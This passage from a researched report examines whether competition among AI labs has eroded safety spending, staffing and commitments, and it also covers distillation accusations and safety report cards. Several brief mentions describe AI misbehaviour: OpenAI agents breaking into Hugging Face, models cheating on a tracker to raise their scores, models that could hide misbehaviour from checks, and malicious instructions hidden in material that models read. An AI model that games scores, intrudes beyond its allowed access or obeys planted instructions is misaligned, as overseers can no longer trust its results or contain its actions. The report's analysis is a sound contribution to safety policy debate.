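In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by those models, but acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, could not be certain whether R1 had been distilled from OpenAI's models, but he told Scientific American that other labs' attempts to repeat DeepSeek's method suggested it worked well enough without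 distillation.

The accusations grew in 2026. On 12 February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, and it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) also described Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had secretly sent its customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers.

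The US government took up the companies' complaint. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for copying American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day the White House accused groups based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

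The dates in the agencies' account of R1 are inconsistent. They said DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they gave. The claims about 2026 are more detailed, and Anthropic can see how people use its accounts. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that nobody has independently published the logs or training data that would prove these claims, and Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

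If the agencies are right that Chinese labs mainly copy American models, the case for hurrying to stay ahead of China is weaker. A lab that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the labs it copies, and would probably slow down if they did. Rogoff similarly argued that a permanent race is likely to end in disaster if China can eventually mimic or steal every American breakthrough. This reasoning does not hold to the extent that Chinese labs make their own advances, as DeepSeek did with V3.

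Copying may also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It claimed that the Chinese company Zhipu had copied hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that a US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking so far, and that Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

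One company can only partly solve this problem. In October Anthropic said its new defences had reduced copying by 90 to 99 per cent, though it had turned away significant revenue to do so. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK said that DeepSeek and Moonshot then switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they considered less well defended. If so, Anthropic lost revenue by being careful while much of the copying moved to a competitor's model, which is the kind of problem Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019.

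### How did people in China describe the contest?

Chinese officials blamed the United States for the confrontation. The commerce ministry said distillation was common practice and that American companies also used it, including on Chinese models, and it accused Washington of double standards. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also said it was willing to hold talks on AI.

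Some Chinese scholars made an argument similar to that of the Western researchers of 2019. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the state-run Global Times that Americans feared China would catch up faster if they slowed down or tightened regulation, and he said this fear risked pushing safety aside (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He applied the argument only to the United States, although Chinese companies were also competing hard.

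Remarks by American politicians support part of Xin's description. On 13 September 2026, the day after the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, Trump was asked about slowing down or regulating AI. He said that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also promised "guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, and warned against losing the country's edge over China. These remarks are better evidence that fear of China reduces caution than anything OpenAI did in January 2025, although politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons could say the same things.

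## Have companies spent less on safety as competition grew?

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time a developer devotes to making its systems safe and secure. People who say competition has eroded it can mean that companies spend less in total than before, a smaller share of their budgets, or less than the growing risk requires.

A lab can spend more on safety while devoting a smaller share of its budget to it. Suppose it spends $20 million of a $100 million budget on safety one year, and $60 million of a $900 million budget three years later. Its safety spending has tripled, but the share has fallen from 20 per cent to just under 7. Whether $60 million is enough depends on how much safety work the lab's new systems need. It is plenty if they need $40 million of work, but only half of what the lab should spend if they need $120 million.

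Askell, Brundage and Hadfield predicted that a company with competitors would spend less on safety than one without, so a company could spend more every year and still be consistent with their prediction. Most of the public argument has been about whether spending fell over time, which would be easier to observe.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the next four years.

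The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded, because they limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. Epoch AI put OpenAI's data-centre capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, after growth of about threefold a year since 2023, which implies roughly 0.2 gigawatts in 2023. A fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. If the company reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, the share will fall to about 0.3 per cent. These shares would be higher if OpenAI was also counting chips it had ordered but not yet received. It was also unclear whether the team would get this much computing power every year or in total over the four years.

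OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that Superalignment never came close to receiving 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Less than one of the four years had passed, so OpenAI could in principle have made up the difference later, but it dissolved the team that month and moved the work to other research groups.

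Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. He resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike led the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, so he was well placed to know whether it did.

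In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and added monitoring with an overhead of about 20 per cent. That means about 20 extra units of computing for every 100 that a job would otherwise need, or about a sixth of the new total. Unlike the 2023 pledge, the overhead grows with the work it applies to. But the extra computing is used to monitor AI systems, while the pledge was for research into making them trustworthy, so it does not fulfil the pledge.

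### How do labs divide their computing power?

Researchers have estimated how much computing the labs use to develop models and how much they use to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a paper by the economist Li Gan, collects several of Epoch AI's estimates and the figures in Anthropic's registration statement, the document the company filed before listing its shares.

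| Company and period | Share of spending on computing power | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60 per cent | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62 per cent | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73 per cent | Everything except paying customers |

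The figures from Anthropic's filing include free users and the company's internal use, so they do not show that research took 73 per cent. None of the figures separates safety from other research. Epoch AI also broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. Epoch AI had no category for safety and could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

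AI companies, like outsiders, may not know how much they spend on safety. In its filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as one pool that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to Gan's paper. A company that plans this way has no separate record of safety spending ready to publish.

Anthropic did publish an estimate in September 2026, which Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research done by AI itself, the figure was 12 per cent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. If research used 73 per cent of Anthropic's computing power, safety's share of the total would be a little over 4 per cent.

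The estimate covers one company from 13 to 20 July, and staff labelled the work as best they could. That week may have been unusual. During a large training run, for instance, safety's share would look small even if the safety teams were working as normal. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research may need less computing than training frontier models does, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Studying how an existing model reaches its answers takes far fewer chips than training its successor.

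Most importantly, there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it cannot show a fall or a rise. Later comparisons may be possible, because Anthropic has said it will publish the measurements regularly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expected the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace, but this referred to all the measurements, and the paper does not say that safety's share in particular would rise.

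### How many people work on safety?

Labs do not regularly publish the size of their safety teams, so most of what outsiders know comes from departures and announcements. More people have publicly left OpenAI than any other lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, also left, and OpenAI dissolved his team, which advised the company on its readiness for AGI. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready.

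A company can close a safety team and continue its work by moving the researchers to other groups. The headcount stays the same, though the researchers may have less protection when a product deadline approaches. Researchers also move between companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar work there, so the industry as a whole did not lose him.

Google DeepMind was expanding its safety staff over the same period. Rohin Shah and his colleagues wrote in August 2024 that their safety and alignment team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024, nearly doubling in total. The number of safety researchers across the leading labs therefore probably did not fall, even though it fell sharply at one of them for a time.

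The field has grown outside the labs too. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety in companies, universities and non-profits in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025. Such counts depend on who qualifies, and his cover people concerned with the most serious risks but leave out many who work on fairness, privacy or ordinary reliability. Still, the estimate nearly tripled in three years, so small changes in the definition would not reverse the increase.

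### Do the labs publish less safety research?

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET at Georgetown, found that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but that they made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. Counting papers seems more objective than relying on departures, but these figures end in the year ChatGPT was released. They show how small safety research was when the commercial race began, not how the race affected it.

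For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a Google language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He estimated that the safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. This contradicts the usual view of which company cares most about safety.

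The result is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's 59 posts cover 2016 to 2025, or about six a year, so one or two posts can noticeably change a year's safety share. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate site that the count left out. Finke accepted the criticism and suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have become more vocal. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look low.

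Secrecy distorts the share of a lab's publications that are about safety. If a lab completes 80 capability projects and 20 safety projects a year and publishes them all, 20 per cent of its publications are about safety. If it then keeps 60 of the capability projects secret, the share rises to 50 per cent, although its researchers are doing the same work. The leading labs have published less about their methods since 2023, so a rising share of safety papers may show only that they are withholding more of their capability research.

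### How much do governments spend?

Governments could fund some of the safety work that companies leave undone. Britain has provided the most money. It gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024.

These budgets were new, so public spending on AI safety clearly rose after ChatGPT, but they are small compared with what the companies spend. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its filing. That is about $61 million a day, so the British institute's yearly budget would have covered about a day and a half.

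Even with a much larger budget, an institute could replace only part of companies' safety work. It can test models that developers share with it and fund research that anyone may use, but it cannot decide how a company trains its next model or how many people review the results.

### What did the researchers who left in 2026 say?

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an equally severe incident.

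The growth in safety teams does not contradict Benton's claim that companies underinvest in safety, because a company could raise both the amount and the share it spends on safety and still spend too little. His time on the safety team gave him a better view of its resources than outsiders have. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reported that he wanted companies to meet minimum safety standards and let independent assessors check them. He had a professional interest in outside evaluation because he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, though he may well have chosen the job because he already believed in such evaluation.

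Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September drew far more attention. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". But Coxon trained models and did not work on safety, and his complaint was that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported. His account is evidence about how fast the companies were moving, but adds little about how they divided their budgets.

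The day after Benton's post, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced the risks required more prudence than Anthropic had shown, and promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems that employees have. Altman said OpenAI would accept similar oversight. Five days later, Anthropic released its computing figures, which outsiders could check. None of these steps committed either company to a particular level of safety spending.

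### What counts as safety work?

Much of the disagreement about safety spending comes from work that also has a commercial purpose. Labs train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots less likely to help with crimes or insult users. The same training makes them follow instructions, which makes them better products. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps a dangerous system away from criminals and protects the company's most valuable property.

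How a company classifies mixed work can greatly change its reported safety share. Suppose a lab uses 6 per cent of its research computing purely for safety and another 10 per cent for work that helps safety and capability equally. Its safety share is 6 per cent under Anthropic's rule, but would be 16 per cent if all the mixed work counted as safety. A company that wanted to look responsible could therefore raise its reported share without changing its research.

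AI that does research makes it even harder to separate safety spending from other spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If so, some of the cost of building one is an investment in safety. But the same system could design a more powerful successor, and the company decides how to use it only after building it. Until then, the amount spent on it is a poor measure of investment in safety.

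Several measures would therefore be more useful than one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommended that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time and how computing power is distributed. They also suggested that governments collect some of this data confidentially and publish only industry totals, so that companies need not reveal their figures to rivals. A company could still overstate how much of its work is safety work in a confidential report, but an auditor who could see several measures at once would be more likely to notice.

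### How does spending compare with a third?

The best-known proposal for minimum safety spending is much higher than any share a lab has reported. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in Science in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That category is broader than the one behind Anthropic's 6 per cent, and it includes staff as well as computing, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

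A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic was well short of spending a third of its research budget on safety. If computing makes up 60 per cent of a lab's research budget and 6 per cent of that computing goes to safety, safety computing takes up 3.6 per cent of the budget. To bring safety up to a third, the lab would have to spend almost three quarters of its non-computing research money on it. If computing made up 80 per cent of the budget, safety could not reach a third even if every researcher worked on nothing else. Only reclassifying a great deal of mixed work as safety could close the gap.

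The proposed third is a goal, and nobody has shown that it is the right number. Gan's model illustrates why showing this would be difficult. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, since a lab learns some things by studying the models it has released, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If *s* is the percentage of all computing that goes to safety, and 5 per cent is the normal level, the speed of safety learning is ½ + ½√(*s*/5). Raising *s* from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 per cent to a third speeds up learning by about 80 per cent, but uses almost seven times as much computing for safety.

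In this model, it also matters when safety gets its computing power. Gan starts by assuming a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI during 18 months of very rapid progress. Taking computing power from customers to raise safety's share to a constant 14.8 per cent cuts that chance to 58 per cent. A schedule that takes as much from customers, but gives safety more than a third of all computing power at the start and only 5 per cent by the halfway point, cuts it to 51 per cent. The early work helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces the risk for the rest of the period. These percentages depend on the assumed 75 per cent and are not estimates of the real danger, but they suggest that a fixed share is a crude target.

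Gan also considered who should give up the computing power for extra safety work. Slowing capability work is the cheaper option when research already uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's computing power, and Anthropic may be above that threshold, judging by its 2026 accounts. No rule requires companies to make this transfer, and the White House accord of September 2026 did not set an amount of computing power for safety.

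### Amount, share and adequacy

Anthropic has almost certainly increased the amount it spends on safety. Its quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure grew fourfold in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. If research's share of that total did not fall, spending on computing for safety could have shrunk only if safety took about 24 per cent of research computing in mid-2025. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests the share was that high. The safety field and DeepMind's safety team have also grown, which suggests that spending rose beyond Anthropic. It is less clear that spending rose at OpenAI, at least in 2024, when the company lost about half of one group of safety staff and reportedly refused its main safety team the chips it had promised.

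Whether the share has fallen is much less certain, because no two measurements of it have used the same method. A fall in safety's share of computing is plausible, since the cost of training frontier models has risen so quickly. OpenAI's total computing tripled every year from 2023 to 2025, so its safety computing would have had to triple every year to keep its share. But a lab might reasonably spend a smaller share on safety if the work does not become more expensive as models grow. A fall would be more worrying if safety researchers were asking for computing and not getting it, as Leike said had happened to his team.

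Critics and companies agree more about whether safety work is adequate than about anything else. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all said or accepted that AI might be advancing too fast for safety measures to keep up, according to Business Standard. Chief executives have a commercial reason to describe their models as powerful, but little reason to admit that their safeguards are lagging. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought that another year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research, which implies that they had not yet done enough.

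The amount of safety work a lab needs may also be growing faster than its budget. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised new safety and security measures. If models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each level of capability before the next.

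AI could also speed up safety research. Judging by Anthropic's 12 per cent figure, its safety researchers seem to be using AI agents at least as heavily as their colleagues. But Chan and colleagues warned that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability, because it is harder to measure. An agent can quickly check whether a new training method raises a test score, but it is much harder to check whether a model has become safer or only better at hiding its misbehaviour.

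## Have safety practices and commitments weakened?

Since 2021 the leading labs have added many safety practices, meaning the tests, safeguards and reports they have in place now. But several have weakened their commitments, meaning what they promise to do if their models become dangerous. A lab can spend more on safety and still rush its tests or abandon a promise to stop.

### Shorter tests and late reports

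The best-known reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed tests for dangerous abilities in GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

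The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. The Decoder noted that these reports came shortly before OpenAI published new safety rules, which combine automated tests with in-depth reviews.

Automation partly justifies the shorter testing. Labs now release several models a year, many of them improved versions of earlier ones, and six months of testing for each would be excessive. But automated tests find only the dangers that someone has thought to look for, so they might have missed what GPT-4's testers found in their third month. The evidence that testing has become shorter is mostly anonymous testimony about OpenAI, which has not published testing times that would confirm or refute it.

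Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, and published a safety report the next month. The companies may have done the tests on time and written them up slowly, but outsiders couldn't tell.

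### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of AI ability that could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement. The April 2025 revision added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to make tests for spreading disinformation voluntary.

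The conditions make the clause milder than its critics suggested. A company that follows them can never have the weakest safeguards in the industry, so the clause cannot start a race to the bottom. If other developers start one, the clause still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards most of the way, because they only have to be stronger than those of the least careful developer.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reckless company has created a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that each further company that drops its safeguards adds 1 percentage point. Each can truthfully call its own addition small, but if five companies drop their safeguards for this reason, the chance rises to 15 per cent.

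### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic made the clearest change to a commitment. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections, and promised to stop if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from around the same time, calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

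Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it had revised four times by July.

| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its protections fall behind | Danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" |
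| May 2025 | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | If a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if it falls short of rivals that all have strong protections | On its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
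| July 2026 | As in February, but in other cases "we would strongly consider pausing" | As in February |

Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in stages. Williams and Freund traced the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe used to direct. In 2023 Anthropic let itself loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a footnote extending this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2026 rewrite moved this exception, by then 16 months old, into the main text.

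Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong future protections and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The most important example is security against theft by governments, which Anthropic had expected to need for its most capable future models but now lists only among recommendations for the industry.

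Anthropic's remaining promises to delay may rarely apply. One applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, but the leading labs have been only months apart. Another applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That evidence would have to come from the kind of checking that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020, and most of that checking does not exist yet.

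### Why did Anthropic change it?

Anthropic said its main reason was a "collective action problem", using the language of the 2019 papers. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

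Anthropic had rejected a similar argument in its 2023 policy. A footnote said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", the company would not relax its safety levels because of other companies' models. The 2026 policy says that the situation it guards against "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened its promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected a rival to be careless.

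A second reason has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to add very costly protections or even stop, which gave the company a motive to conclude otherwise. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate a junior researcher's work, but that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If a model had that ability, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The policy's rewrite two weeks later dropped both the threshold and this requirement.

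Anthropic had been considering the change long before then, although the timing looks convenient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing regardless of what its rivals did.

Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically abandoning hard commitments. Williams and Freund began with a similar view but became more positive. They pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place and had promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about that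 to a promise it would not keep.

That is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but a weaker one of the policy's effect on safety. A company that breaks a well-known promise damages its reputation, even if it always had a legal right to break it, so it has some reason to keep the promise. Williams and Freund accepted this point. They also worried that companies which had copied Anthropic's framework would now weaken their own commitments as Anthropic had, without adopting the new reports.

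Anthropic's record under the earlier versions was decent but imperfect. After the first year it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late. More seriously, some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make a model look less dangerous than it was. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it decided that the standard need not protect against certain insiders. It said the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on theft by employees. That may be correct, but a company that writes its own rules can change them shortly before they become inconvenient.

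### What has become stronger?

In 2021 no leading lab had a published safety framework. Anthropic published the first, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar ones by March 2026. System cards and outside testing before release were not standard in 2021 either, but the largest American labs now use both for most major models. These companies added the practices as competition intensified, which a simple race-to-the-bottom account would not predict.

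In April 2026, six weeks after weakening its safety promise, Anthropic made its most cautious decision, which was to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's skill at hacking. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

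None of the four danger thresholds in Anthropic's February policy concerned hacking, so the company seems to have withheld the model on its own judgement, not because of a written commitment. Withholding it also advertised how capable it was, so Anthropic may have given up less than it appeared to. The decision is still good evidence that a lab with close rivals will sometimes hold back a valuable product.

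Anthropic's restraint lasted about two months. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The government later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic had limited its earlier model by choice, but the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July.

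A Chinese company has also made a commercial sacrifice for safety. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, and the model scored lower on a hacking test as a result. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the material back in. Even so, Moonshot made its product worse at something that cybersecurity customers would pay for.

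### How high is the legal floor?

Companies are now legally required to do some of what they once did voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its officials have had the power to fine those developers since August 2026.

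Williams and Freund regard the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, which legislators then turned into law. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, because a company adopted a burdensome practice, its rivals followed, and governments then made it harder for any of them to stop.

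But the American laws let companies set much of the standard. California requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the developer decides what the framework says. If the developer makes a significant change, it has to publish the new text and its reasons, which Anthropic did in February without the law requiring it. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

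The penalties are modest too. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, enough to pay for about 24 minutes of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in mid-2026. European fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. The EU's code of practice is also stricter, because its signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the most serious risks acceptable. The code is optional, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the law.

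Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that outside rules raise the "bottom" to which companies can race. These laws have raised it a little. Large developers must now publish a safety framework to operate in California, although a weak one is enough.

### What do the report cards show?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. For the newest, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Seven experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

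| Edition | Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ | F | D− | Not graded |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ | C | C− | D | D | F |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D | D |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | F |

The grades rose during 2025 and then mostly stalled or fell. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, one (Meta) improved, three kept their grades and four dropped. Some of these changes were small. OpenAI's grade fell in 2026, for example, but its average of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026, which could have lowered a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing.

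The reviewers criticized the companies' commitments most severely. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers, and had moved away from earlier bans on military use. The companies' safety frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds or truly independent audits. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full framework.

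The Index warrants caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated strong action against AI risks and that several of the reviewers share its worries. They include David Krueger, who argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI is structural. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose customers choose and add their own safeguards.

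The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and all three that received an F were among the four that didn't. A company may be safer than its grade suggests if it is secretive, or less safe if it writes thorough documents. The institute openly wants the Index to put pressure on companies' reputations, so the Index is meant to change their behaviour as well as measure it.

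Tests of the models themselves give different results. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A single overall grade would hide the fact that Google came near the bottom on one test and top on another.

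### Did OpenAI's models escape because of haste?

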